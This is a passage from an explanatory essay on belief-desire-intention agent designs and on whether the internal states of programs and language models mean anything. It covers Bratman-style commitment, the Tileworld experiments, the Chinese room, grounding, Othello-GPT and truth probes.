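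Yoav Shoham, whose cooperative light switch appeared above, came to the subject from programming languages. His *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) proposed writing software as a society of agents, each with beliefs, capabilities and commitments, which send one another messages of fixed types such as informing, requesting and promising. In one example, a welding robot called Calvin has promised to weld ten cars for Alfred. At a quarter past twelve, Brenda asks it to weld four more. Calvin refuses because six of Alfred's cars are still waiting and Alfred won't release it from the promise. The program that runs the plant then orders Calvin to weld two of Brenda's cars first. Shoham's agents have no store of desires, and their commitments are owed to somebody, unlike intentions in Bratman's sense. But a commitment leads an agent to refuse later requests that conflict with it, much as Bratman's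 plan to meet his friend ruled out taking the afternoon limousine.

### The stores and the loop

Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave the standard description of a BDI program in *BDI Agents*. They began with an ideal version whose beliefs include everything that follows from them. No computer could run it, so they simplified it to something close to PRS.

In the practical version, the belief store holds plain facts about the present, with no "if" or "or" in them, and the program overwrites a fact when it changes. The desire store holds objectives, which can conflict. An air-traffic program might aim to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get as many aircraft as possible onto the runway, even when it can't do all three. The program also has a library of plans that a programmer wrote beforehand. The intention store holds the plans that the program has adopted. The program keeps these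 in a stack, working on the plan at the top and returning to the one beneath when it has finished.

The program then repeats a short cycle:

1. Read any new events, such as messages, sensor readings and goals, and revise the beliefs to match.
2. Find every plan in the library that responds to one of these events and whose conditions fit the current beliefs. These plans are the options.
3. Discard options that conflict with current intentions, and choose among the rest.
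4. Add the chosen plans to the intentions.
5. Execute one step.
6. Drop any goal or intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

Suppose a programmer had built the traveller's booking program this way, without a language model. Here are three plans from its library in the style of AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996:

```
+!in_vienna(friday) : open(Flight, friday)
    <- !fare_settled(Flight);
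       pay(Flight).

+!fare_settled(Flight) : fare(Flight, Price) & Price <= 200
    <- hold(Flight).

+!fare_settled(Flight) : fare(Flight, Price) & Price > 200
    <- get_approval(Flight, Price).
```

The part before the colon is the event that triggers the plan, and "+!" means that a new goal has appeared. The conditions are between the colon and the arrow, and the steps are after the arrow. A step that begins with an exclamation mark sets a further goal. Words with a capital letter are blanks that the program fills in. So the first plan means that when the goal of being in Vienna on Friday appears, and some flight that day has seats, the program settles the fare for that flight and then pays for it.

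In the first cycle, the program believes that the evening flight has seats and costs 180 euros. The traveller's request arrives as a new goal. The first plan matches this goal, with the evening flight filling the blank, and the program has no earlier intentions that could conflict with the plan, so it adopts it. The plan's first step adds the goal of settling the fare to the queue of events. Nothing has succeeded or become impossible yet, so the program drops nothing.

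Before the second cycle, the airline raises the fare to 240 euros and a railway company advertises a cheap night train to Vienna. The program overwrites the old fare. Only one of its two plans for settling a fare now fits, the approval plan for fares above 200 euros. The library also has a plan for following up special offers, which makes the night train an option. The program discards the train without checking its price, because it already intends to put the traveller on a flight that evening. It places the approval plan on top of the stack, sends her a message and suspends the intention until she answers. If she agrees, it removes the approval plan and pays.

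When the program adopted the first plan, it left open how it would settle the fare. If it had chosen all its steps in the first cycle, it would have planned to hold a seat at a price that no longer existed. Bratman's partial plans have the same advantage for people, who choose a destination first and fill in the details later.

### When to think again

The program could have compared the train with the flight and might have found a better trip, but it didn't because thinking takes time. In textbook decision theory, an agent chooses whatever action has the highest expected value at each moment. Bratman and colleagues pointed out that a real agent needs time to calculate this, and the longer it calculates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines the answer. Conventional software has the opposite problem, because it runs to the end of its instructions even if they have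 become pointless.

Suppose a robot takes two seconds to think and one second to move a square, and a reward ten squares away will vanish in twenty seconds. If the robot thinks once and then moves, it arrives after twelve seconds. If it thinks before every move, it needs thirty seconds and misses the reward. But if the reward vanishes after five seconds instead, the robot that thought only once keeps moving towards an empty square for another seven seconds, while the one that thinks before every move notices the next time it thinks. A robot that thinks once and checks after each move that the reward is still there avoids both problems, provided that checking takes almost no time.

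An intention, in engineering terms, is a record of the last decision that lets the program act without making the decision again. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three policies for giving up such a record. A blindly committed program refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A single-minded one accepts changes in its beliefs and drops its intentions accordingly. An open-minded one does so for changes in its desires as well. The booking program would behave differently under each:

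| Policy | The airline cancels the evening flight | The traveller no longer wants to go |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps trying to buy the ticket | Buys the ticket |
| Single-minded | Drops the plan | Buys the ticket |
| Open-minded | Drops the plan | Drops the plan |

Rao and Georgeff leave the choice of commitment policy to the user because different applications need different policies, even though open-minded commitment looks best in the table. They describe OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that worked out the landing order was single-minded, so it kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It ignored a change of wind as long as every aircraft could still meet its landing time, whereas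 decision theory would require a new calculation whenever the wind changed.

All this depends on Rao and Georgeff's stated assumption that the program can instantly recognise a significant change. In the Sydney case, it only has to compare an expected arrival time with an assigned one. If working out whether a change matters takes as long as making a new plan, commitment saves no time.

### Bold and cautious robots

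In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff measured the value of commitment in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had designed for such experiments. A robot moved around the grid collecting points, which appeared, disappeared and changed in value. Kinny and Georgeff varied the speed of these changes and recorded how efficiently the robot collected points. A cautious robot reconsidered its plan at every change, and a bold one kept to its plan.

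*The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, gives the results. Georgeff uses "bold" there for a robot that replans only at crucial moments, though strictly a bold robot finishes its plan before it reconsiders anything. The robot that replanned at crucial moments did better than the cautious one. A robot that never reconsidered also beat the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but it quickly fell behind when the world changed fast. Georgeff concluded that a program should commit to plans and be able to reconsider them at the right moments.

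In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. Her robot carried tiles to holes and earned more if their shapes matched. It burned more fuel the more tiles it carried and had to visit a filling station, so it had more to deliberate about. She tested fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials of 80,000 time steps each.

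More committed robots tended to do better, though beyond a certain point further commitment made no difference. The gap between the most and the least committed robot was modest, and largest at intermediate rates of change. When the world changes slowly, there are few new options to ignore, and the robot usually has time to consider them. As changes come faster, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity, since the robot can complete only a few of its tasks. At the fastest rate both robots scored very badly, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

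Pollack's most committed robot never did worse than the least committed one, even in worlds where Georgeff would expect a robot that never reconsidered to fail. This is probably because her filter let through any option important enough to trigger an override that the designer had set in advance, so even the most committed robot could change its plans. Both experiments took place in toy worlds, and Pollack says that she gave up realism for control. They still show that a store of intentions can improve a program's performance, and under what conditions, so the store is more than a label.

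### Are the labels justified?

Programmers can give a variable any name they like. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers who called parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" misled other people, and above all themselves, about what they had built. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his charge that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The paper also gives examples of the habit from decades later, such as IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages".

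Georgeff writes that, in computational terms, beliefs are "just some way of representing the state of the world". A belief may be no more than the value of a variable, a goal may also be a variable, and intentions may be a set of running processes that the computer can interrupt. But he thinks that any program needs these components if it has limited time and can observe only part of a changing world. It has to store information about what it can't currently observe, what its goals are and which actions it has chosen. Ordinary software keeps no record of why it executes each task, so it can't recover from a failure unless a programmer has foreseen it. A person who misses a train can find another way because she remembers where she was going.

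Shoham replied to McDermott more directly. He said that if the labels were arbitrary, one could swap "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components F112 and F358. Suppose we rename the booking program's two stores this way. Someone who had never seen the original labels would notice that the entries in F112 change whenever the airline sends a message, while those in F358 survive a change of fare, lead to further steps and rule out the night train. She could tell which store the programmer had called "beliefs" and which "intentions", and the program would stop working if she swapped their contents. The original names therefore indicate something about what the stores do.

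Soar, another program design, has a counterpart to intentions under a different name. Its builders justified the design by cognitive psychology, whereas BDI designers looked to philosophy and logic. Soar selects "operators", which restrict the further operators it will consider and stay selected until a termination condition holds. Milind Tambe, a Soar researcher who contributed to the discussion by Georgeff and colleagues, identified selected operators with intentions. Soar's builders hadn't used the word "intention", so wishful naming can't explain the resemblance.

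Shoham required more than distinguishable parts: a precise theory of the mental state, roughly consistent with common sense; a demonstration that the corresponding part of the machine obeys the theory; and evidence that the theory helps people analyse or design the machine. His model case was a network of processors. Engineers say that a processor *knows* something if it is true in every state of the network that is compatible with the processor's own state. Under this definition, a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows, which is false of people but harmless for simple networks. The definition helped engineers prove that their protocols worked.

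By this standard, the labels have to be justified separately for each program. Pollack points out that PRS leaves it to the designer to specify how beliefs, desires and intentions affect a program's reasoning. Bratman said that people's intentions filter their options, but PRS does not require a program's intentions to do so. If the booking program's designer had left out the check for conflicts, the program's "intentions" would have been closer to a to-do list, and it might have bought both the flight and the train ticket.

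In *Communication Breakdown?*, Kibble doubts that a BDI program has any propositional or conceptual knowledge, and this kind of test can't settle whether it does. He describes the program's "beliefs" as data structures that represent some aspects of the world. He draws on Davidson, who held that nobody can have a single belief without having many others and being able to draw inferences among them. The booking program has an entry for an open flight but no entries about what a flight is, and it can't infer that a person on the evening flight will not be in Lisbon at midnight. McCarthy would have replied by ascribing only a few narrow beliefs to the program, as he did with his thermostat.

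The labels are therefore partly justified. Bratman characterised intentions largely by their role in planning, and a well-designed BDI program has a part that plays much of this role. But an intention to put someone on a flight is also *about* a flight. If the program's entries don't mean anything to it, its plans don't either, however well those plans filter its options.

### Goals and plans from outside

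The design also doesn't explain where a program's first goals come from. A BDI program can choose which of its goals to pursue and set further ones on the way, but the booking program's goal of getting the traveller to Vienna came from her request. Kibble cites Davidson's remark that an unmanned drone attacks a target because the people who designed and operate it want it to, not because of any desire of its own. So a BDI program has the plans that Posłajko found missing in his talking vacuum cleaner, but not motivations of its own.

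The loop picks plans from the library rather than making them, so the program is stuck if none is suitable. In the Sydney system, an aircraft could have met its landing time by flying low at full speed, but its agent never considered this because the programmers had included only the most fuel-efficient routes. However, people who know the job can read handwritten plans and correct them. When programmers of an air-combat simulator replaced rules written in FORTRAN with a library of plans, the time needed to change a pilot's tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

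The basic design also has no way to learn to improve a plan that keeps failing, although Pollack saw nothing in Bratman's theory that would prevent such learning. She was more concerned about when an agent should fill in the details of a partial plan, which she thought nobody had yet investigated. An agent that fills them in too early rules out options it may need later.

### Adding a language model

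A language model can write a plan for a situation that no programmer foresaw, so an agent that uses one isn't limited to a fixed library of plans. Programmers have also begun to keep something like the BDI stores in ordinary language. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents built by Park and colleagues in 2023, whose memories are text files with sentences about what the agent has observed and what it wants. These sentences can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, and their presence in the memory directly affects what the agent does. So these agents have counterparts to the belief and desire stores. But a sentence about a plan doesn't by itself keep out conflicting options, because it is only one part of the model's input and may have little effect on the output.

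One way to combine the two designs is to let a BDI program run the loop and call the language model for particular jobs. The model might turn the traveller's email into a goal and a few facts, or draft a plan when nothing in the library fits. The BDI program would still decide what to adopt and when to drop it. Before adopting a draft, it could check that every step is an action it can perform and that no step conflicts with its current intentions. It could also save a successful plan in the library, so it wouldn't have to call the model next time.

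Or the language model can stay in control, as it does in most current agents, while the harness keeps a separate record of intentions. Suppose the traveller's program decides at 10:00 to rebook her at noon unless she objects. The harness records the plan, the time and the conditions for dropping it. At 11:00 the model finds the cheap night train and requests a booking. The harness checks the request against the record and rejects it. The plan stays in place until noon even though the model retains nothing between calls, and an engineer can look up what the program intends. The record also reduces the number of calls to the model, each of which takes time and costs money. A program that reconsidered every decision at every step would have the same trouble as the cautious robot in the Tileworld.

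Both combinations can fail when text is turned into an entry in a store. If the traveller writes back "Is noon really the latest we can do this?", the model might record the question as an objection, and the harness would then drop the plan, as its rules require. A handwritten BDI program avoids this mistake by accepting only messages in a fixed format, so she couldn't have asked it the question in her own words.

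## Whether a machine's internal states mean anything

The plans in the booking program's library would work just as well with other words in them. A theatre could change "flight" to "performance" and "in Vienna" to "has a ticket", keep the same rules, and use the program to sell seats for a play. The computer would go through the same steps because it only compares strings of characters and never uses their meanings. So the entry for an open flight seems to be about a flight only because programmers and travellers read it that way. If so, the program has no beliefs of its own, since a belief has to be about something even if no one else interprets it.

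### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave this objection its best-known form in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, although the story doesn't say. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that the program literally understood the story.

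Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room while people outside passed him papers:

1. They give him a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which characters to send back.

Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (background knowledge about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and they call the characters he sends back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers the questions equally well. But he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. He has everything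 that a computer running the program has, so if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either.

Searle later turned this into an argument with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. The premises are that programs are purely formal (they operate on symbols by their shape), that minds have contents, and that form alone is not enough for content. The room is meant to support the third premise. Searle concluded that no program is enough by itself for a mind. He still believed that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He thought an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers could think too, but that it would not get those powers from its program.

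The systems reply holds that the man in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

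A man who memorises a program may not be identical with whatever the program produces. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that if someone asked in Chinese "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer would not report Searle's breakfast, because Searle's memories and opinions play no part in the Chinese answers. Cole and Ned Block compared the case to two people sharing one head, one of whom could understand Chinese even if the other didn't. Similarly, an English speaker understands English although no single neuron in the speaker's brain does. Searle therefore can't infer "nothing here understands" from "I don't understand". This doesn't show that anything does understand, and Searle had some reason to complain that supporters of the systems reply simply insisted that something did.

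According to the robot reply, Searle is right that the room contains no understanding, but a computer connected to the world through a robot's camera and arms could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching characters.

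Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that a little man shuffling papers is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, not that every link is wrong. David Chalmers made a related point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The argument fails because following a recipe also involves ingredients and an oven. Similarly, a running program, unlike one printed on paper, is a physical process, and its causes and effects might give its states meaning. The robot reply therefore survives, although, as Searle noted, it concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough.

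### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and beliefs and desires have it as well as intentions. Searle distinguished the original intentionality of mental states from the derived intentionality of things like sentences, which are about something only because people use them that way. He thought computers have only the derived kind, which they get from their programmers and users.

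Dennett denied that there is any kind of meaning other than derived meaning. He imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and if a worthless metal disc of the same size and weight puts it into that state, the machine has made a mistake. Then its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and metal as the quarter. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the state now signals the Panamanian coin, and accepting an American quarter counts as the mistake. Searle could accept this example, because the machine's states get their meaning from its owners.

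In Dennett's next example, you want to survive until the year 2401, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot that must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots for four centuries. You can't foresee what it will meet, so you build it to make its own plans, some of which may go against your interests. If everything designed for a purpose has only derived intentionality, then so does this robot. But biologists describe human bodies in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection shaped to preserve genes. On this reasoning, human intentionality is derived too. Dennett concluded that we differ from the drinks machine in complexity, and that in our case too there is no fact about what a state means beyond the best account of what it is for.

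One objection is that natural selection, unlike the drinks machine's owners, has no purposes and so can't give our states meaning. Dennett agreed that selection has no foresight, but thought it still gives organs and states functions. This weakens his claim that all meaning is borrowed, because a function that nobody intended isn't borrowed from anybody's mind. It weakens Searle's position more, because if an unthinking process can give our states a function, another might do the same for a machine's. Fred Dretske, who agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, thought that genuine content requires the right history of selection or learning, which a machine that learns could have. So knowing that somebody built a machine isn't enough to decide whether its states mean anything.

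### The dictionary and the octopus

A language model does learn, but a text-only model learns only from words. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese finds each unknown word defined by other unknown words, and never gets from the words to the things they name. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

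Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through a cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how they use the word "tree" and can imitate either of them in small talk. Then one of them invents a catapult and writes about it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't understand what a catapult is or work out how one behaves, because it has only had access to the form of the messages.

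In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) offer three replies to the grounding objection, though they have no firm opinion about what the octopus can represent. The first is that a text-only model is indirectly connected to the world, because cats cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes the model. We accept other indirect connections. A barometer indicates a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. This reply refutes the claim that the model's states have no link to cats. However, a printed encyclopedia is linked to cats in the same way, and its pages mean nothing to it. Some philosophers use such causal chains to argue that a model's words refer to things. They may be right, but the words could refer even if nothing inside the model represented anything.

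Their second reply is that a capable system could form hypotheses about whatever produces its text, as physicists form hypotheses about particles they can't see. Suppose you hear only the results of someone's coin tosses, and he secretly switches between a fair coin and a loaded one. To predict the next result well, you have to track how likely he is to be using the loaded coin. In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on sequences from processes with hidden states like this. The networks' activations formed a geometric pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. This is the best of the three replies, because the experiment shows that a network can learn to track something it has no direct access to. But the processes were small and artificial, and knowing what a catapult is requires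 much more than tracking a hidden coin.

The third reply is that many models now take in images as well as text, and some control robot arms. This weakens Harnad's objection, since such a model can connect the word "cat" with pictures of cats, but not Searle's, which already allowed for a camera. Some philosophers hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, and that representation depends instead on the functions a system's states have acquired through learning.

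### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein then ask what conditions a state must meet to represent anything. They take five from philosophical theories and argue that the activations of language models meet all of them. Their main example is an experiment on Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any opposing discs they trap.

**Carrying information.** Smoke carries information about fire. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that *p* only if, given that state and normal background conditions, the probability of *p* is 1. Others require only that the state make *p* more likely:

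P(*p* | state) > P(*p*)

If half of all flights are full, but 95 per cent are full when a certain pattern of activity occurs in the network, then under the weaker definition, but not the strict one, the pattern carries the information that the flight is full.

Researchers look for information in a model's activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a feature from them. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. They trained probes to tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. Later researchers could also read the board with linear probes, which can do very little calculation of their own.

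A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. In a model of a board game, for instance, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. Fodor required a representation to affect what the system does, and researchers can test this by editing the activations. For example, a model completing the sentence "I ate these" should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing the supposed representation of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely than "apples", the model was using that representation.

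Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations so that the probes read a square as having the other colour. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have reached that board. Memorised games can't explain this. Together with the probe results, this is strong evidence that the model keeps track of the board and uses it to predict moves.

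Fodor also required representations to interact roughly as thoughts do when people reason. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that some models clearly generalise, against the rival explanation that models memorise a vast number of answers and fill the gaps with shallow shortcuts. For example, every game of Othello opens with one of four moves. When Li and colleagues trained a model without any games that began with a particular one of these moves, it did just as well on games it had not been trained on.

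An even clearer case is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got the new ones right too. By then it was placing the numbers around a circle and adding them by rotation, and it no longer had the memorised answers.

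These results refute the claim that networks can only memorise, but they don't show which of a large model's abilities rest on memory. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT gets from moves to board and from board to legal moves using many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a compact version of the rules of Othello. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it tries out future moves on its internal board. Its representation of the board affects its moves, but falls short of what many cognitive scientists mean by a model of the world. There is better evidence of planning in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it wrote poetry, researchers found that features for possible rhyming words were active before it had written the line leading up to them.

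**Sharing structure.** Distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground, and some theorists require a similar match between representations and what they represent. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples only from the north and east, the model could also locate it in the south and west. It still succeeded when they rotated the whole scheme, so it could not have been repeating familiar pairs of grids and labels. It also generalised from the numerical codes for reds to those for blues. These tests measured only the model's answers, but Gurnee and Tegmark examined the internal states of Llama-2, a larger model than Othello-GPT, and found that simple probes could recover the rough positions of cities and landmarks on the globe.

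Shared structure isn't enough to fix what an internal state means, because the same structure can match many things. A branching diagram might represent a family tree, a river system or a company's chain of command. How the system uses the structure has to narrow down the possibilities, so the shared-structure condition adds little without the second one.

**Arising by selection.** A representation must be able to be wrong, and the other conditions have trouble explaining how. Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at flies, and bees sometimes trigger the state too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. On teleosemantic theories, the state means what its function is to detect. Natural selection kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made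 a mistake.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's internal states the way evolution selected the frog's. Training keeps the states that reduce prediction error. Mutations are random and training adjustments are not, but this hardly matters, since in both cases a state persists because of what it does. Researchers can also test whether a model has misrepresented something. If it writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they can check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural, and whether editing the activations to represent a singular subject corrects the verb. If both are true, the model probably got the verb wrong because it misrepresented the subject.

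The "stochastic parrot" objection applies to this condition. In 2021 Bender and colleagues argued that language models only stitch together likely sequences of words, because that is all they are trained to do. Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies, two of which are weak. They reply that people also learn from patterns, but the parrot theorist can say that people do more than that. They also reply that models have abilities nobody trained them for, but the parrot theorist can say that these came from something in the training text. The other two replies succeed together. Representing physics could help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook, and researchers have found representations inside models. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced eyes, and we likewise can't infer from the goal of a training process what means it will produce.

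The objection leaves open whether a model's states are about the world or only about text. The Othello case can't settle this, because the list of moves determines the board position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about the list. Whether a flight is full doesn't follow from any text. Millière and Buckner doubt that predicting the next word is enough to give a state the function of tracking such facts. They report a proposal that later training can give states this function when people rate a model's answers and favour accurate ones, because training then keeps states that help the model answer accurately about the world.

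The five conditions can be met to different degrees, and Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them slightly. Their case for language models is strong on information and causal effect, but less complete on reasoning and on what the states have the function of representing. It is enough to reject the claim that *every* state of *every* program has only the meaning that users give it. The handwritten booking program described at the start differs from language models because its entries did not get their function from training.

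### Does meaning require consciousness?

All five conditions concern causes, structure and history, but Searle came to think that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. A sleeping traveller can still believe that Vienna is in Austria, because the belief only has to be potentially conscious. The philosopher Terry Horgan likewise holds that genuine intentionality depends on states with a felt character. The Chinese room gives this view some intuitive support, since Searle can notice from the inside that he understands English but not Chinese.

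Dennett argued that Searle confused a state's having a meaning with someone's being aware of that meaning. A state in a toddler or a dog can be about a ball even if we know very little about what the toddler or dog experiences. On Searle's view, conscious experience may also make no detectable difference. If a being without consciousness could speak and act exactly as an English speaker does, nobody could tell which of the two understood English, and evolution could not have favoured the one that did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's original argument doesn't directly support his later claim about consciousness. His failure to understand Chinese shows that one conscious man lacks a certain understanding, but it would take a separate argument to show that all understanding has to be conscious.

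If attitudes require at least the potential for consciousness, no probe result could show that a machine has beliefs, desires or intentions. Othello-GPT's internal states could track every disc perfectly and still not be about a board in the way a player's thoughts are. A booking agent without that potential would have only counterparts of attitudes, such as Schwitzgebel's belief\*, though a traveller could still use these to predict its behaviour.

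Requiring consciousness for meaning would not rule out machine attitudes, because some machines might be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. He goes on talking as before, and it is hard to say which chip would end his experience or make his words meaningless. Chalmers thinks it implausible that any would. Searle could insist that meaning fades as the brain tissue goes, but nothing the man does would reveal it. Since there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, this requirement replaces the question of whether a machine's states mean anything with an even harder one.

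### Representing without believing

A state can have a meaning without being a belief, since someone can fear or imagine a thing without taking it to be true. This matters for language models because much of what they process is fiction, speculation or somebody else's opinion. If a user asks "What would I do if the flight were full?", the model may well represent a full flight without taking the flight to be full. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model with beliefs might need to mark internally what it takes to be true, and would have to use that mark in deciding what to write. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a little like a belief, since it directly guides the model's moves. But a human player can also imagine a board that isn't in front of her, and nobody has found Othello-GPT doing that.

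## Looking for beliefs inside language models

If a language model internally represents what it takes to be true, researchers may be able to find that representation. They can't rely on asking the model what it believes, because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and a reported belief may be one of those answers. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. But a language model can't collect winnings, and nobody knows whether it would care about them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking inside the model, where researchers can record every activation and change any of them.

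### Training a truth probe

Researchers train a truth probe to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described a well-known version in 2023. It takes four steps:

1. Collect true and false statements on several topics. Azaria and Mitchell had 6,084 of them, about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, for example, and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" is false.
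2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last word. Information in these models flows only forwards, so in "The earth is round" the activations at "The" cannot reflect the rest of the sentence, but those at "round" can.
3. Train the classifier on all the topics but one, adjusting it until it outputs a number near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. It receives only the activations and never the sentences.
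4. Test it on the remaining topic. A probe that had learned something peculiar to cities should fail on animals.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023; journal version 2025), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the procedure on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters. Their probes classified 69 to 88 per cent of statements correctly on most of the topics left out of training. They reached 97 per cent on a list of capitals, which overlapped heavily with the statements about cities.

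### When a probe finds something other than truth

A probe can pass this test without detecting truth. For example, one trained on the first four statements below might instead detect whether the city and the country often occur together in text.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the names often occur together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Japan | No | No |
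| Tokyo is the capital of Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Tokyo is the capital of France | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not the capital of Japan | Yes | No |

The probe gets all four training statements right and both negations wrong. Its score would remain perfect on any number of new cities as long as no test sentence contained "not".

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some. On negated scientific facts, the accuracy of their probes fell from over 80 per cent to about 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. On negated statements about companies, it fell to between 43 and 56 per cent. They then added the affirmative versions of the test statements and several hundred negations from the other topic to the training data, but the new probes still scored only 53 to 63 per cent.

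In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues responded to this failure with a better probe. We can picture the activations for a statement as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a linear probe measures how far the point lies along one direction. Bürger and colleagues found two directions that matter. Along the first, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without a "not". Along the second, the order is reversed for negations. In simplified form, a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two and gives a statement the score

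score = *t* × (*g* + *n* × *s*)

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *n* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and *g* and *s* are the strengths of the general and the reversing direction. If *g* is 1 and *s* is 2, a true affirmative statement scores 3 and a false one −3, so the probe classifies affirmative statements correctly. But a true negation scores −1 and a false one 1, so the probe gets every negation wrong. Separating the two directions solves this problem, and the improved probe classified 94 per cent of simple statements correctly.

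*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes from a result of this kind with Llama-3-8B that a model can give a wrong answer even when it can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The evidence is that a probe can sometimes read the correct answer from the model's middle layers. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the probe might have extracted information that the model never uses.

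Negation was easy to fix, because anyone can add "not" to a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that nearly coincide with truth in any usable training set, such as being commonly believed, being easy to check online or appearing in textbooks. To separate these from truth, researchers would need many statements that are true but disputed, or false but widely accepted, and those are the hardest to label. The original data already labeled as true the doubtful claim that humans have five senses. If labels contain such errors, a probe for what textbooks say will score higher than a probe for truth. It will then mislead us on questions whose answers we don't know, which are the ones we most want a probe for.

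### Training on consistency instead of labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Nobody tells the probe which is true. It only has to give the two statements numbers that add up to about 1, and to avoid answering 0.5 every time. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are its outputs for the affirmative and the negated statement, training minimizes the average of

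(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

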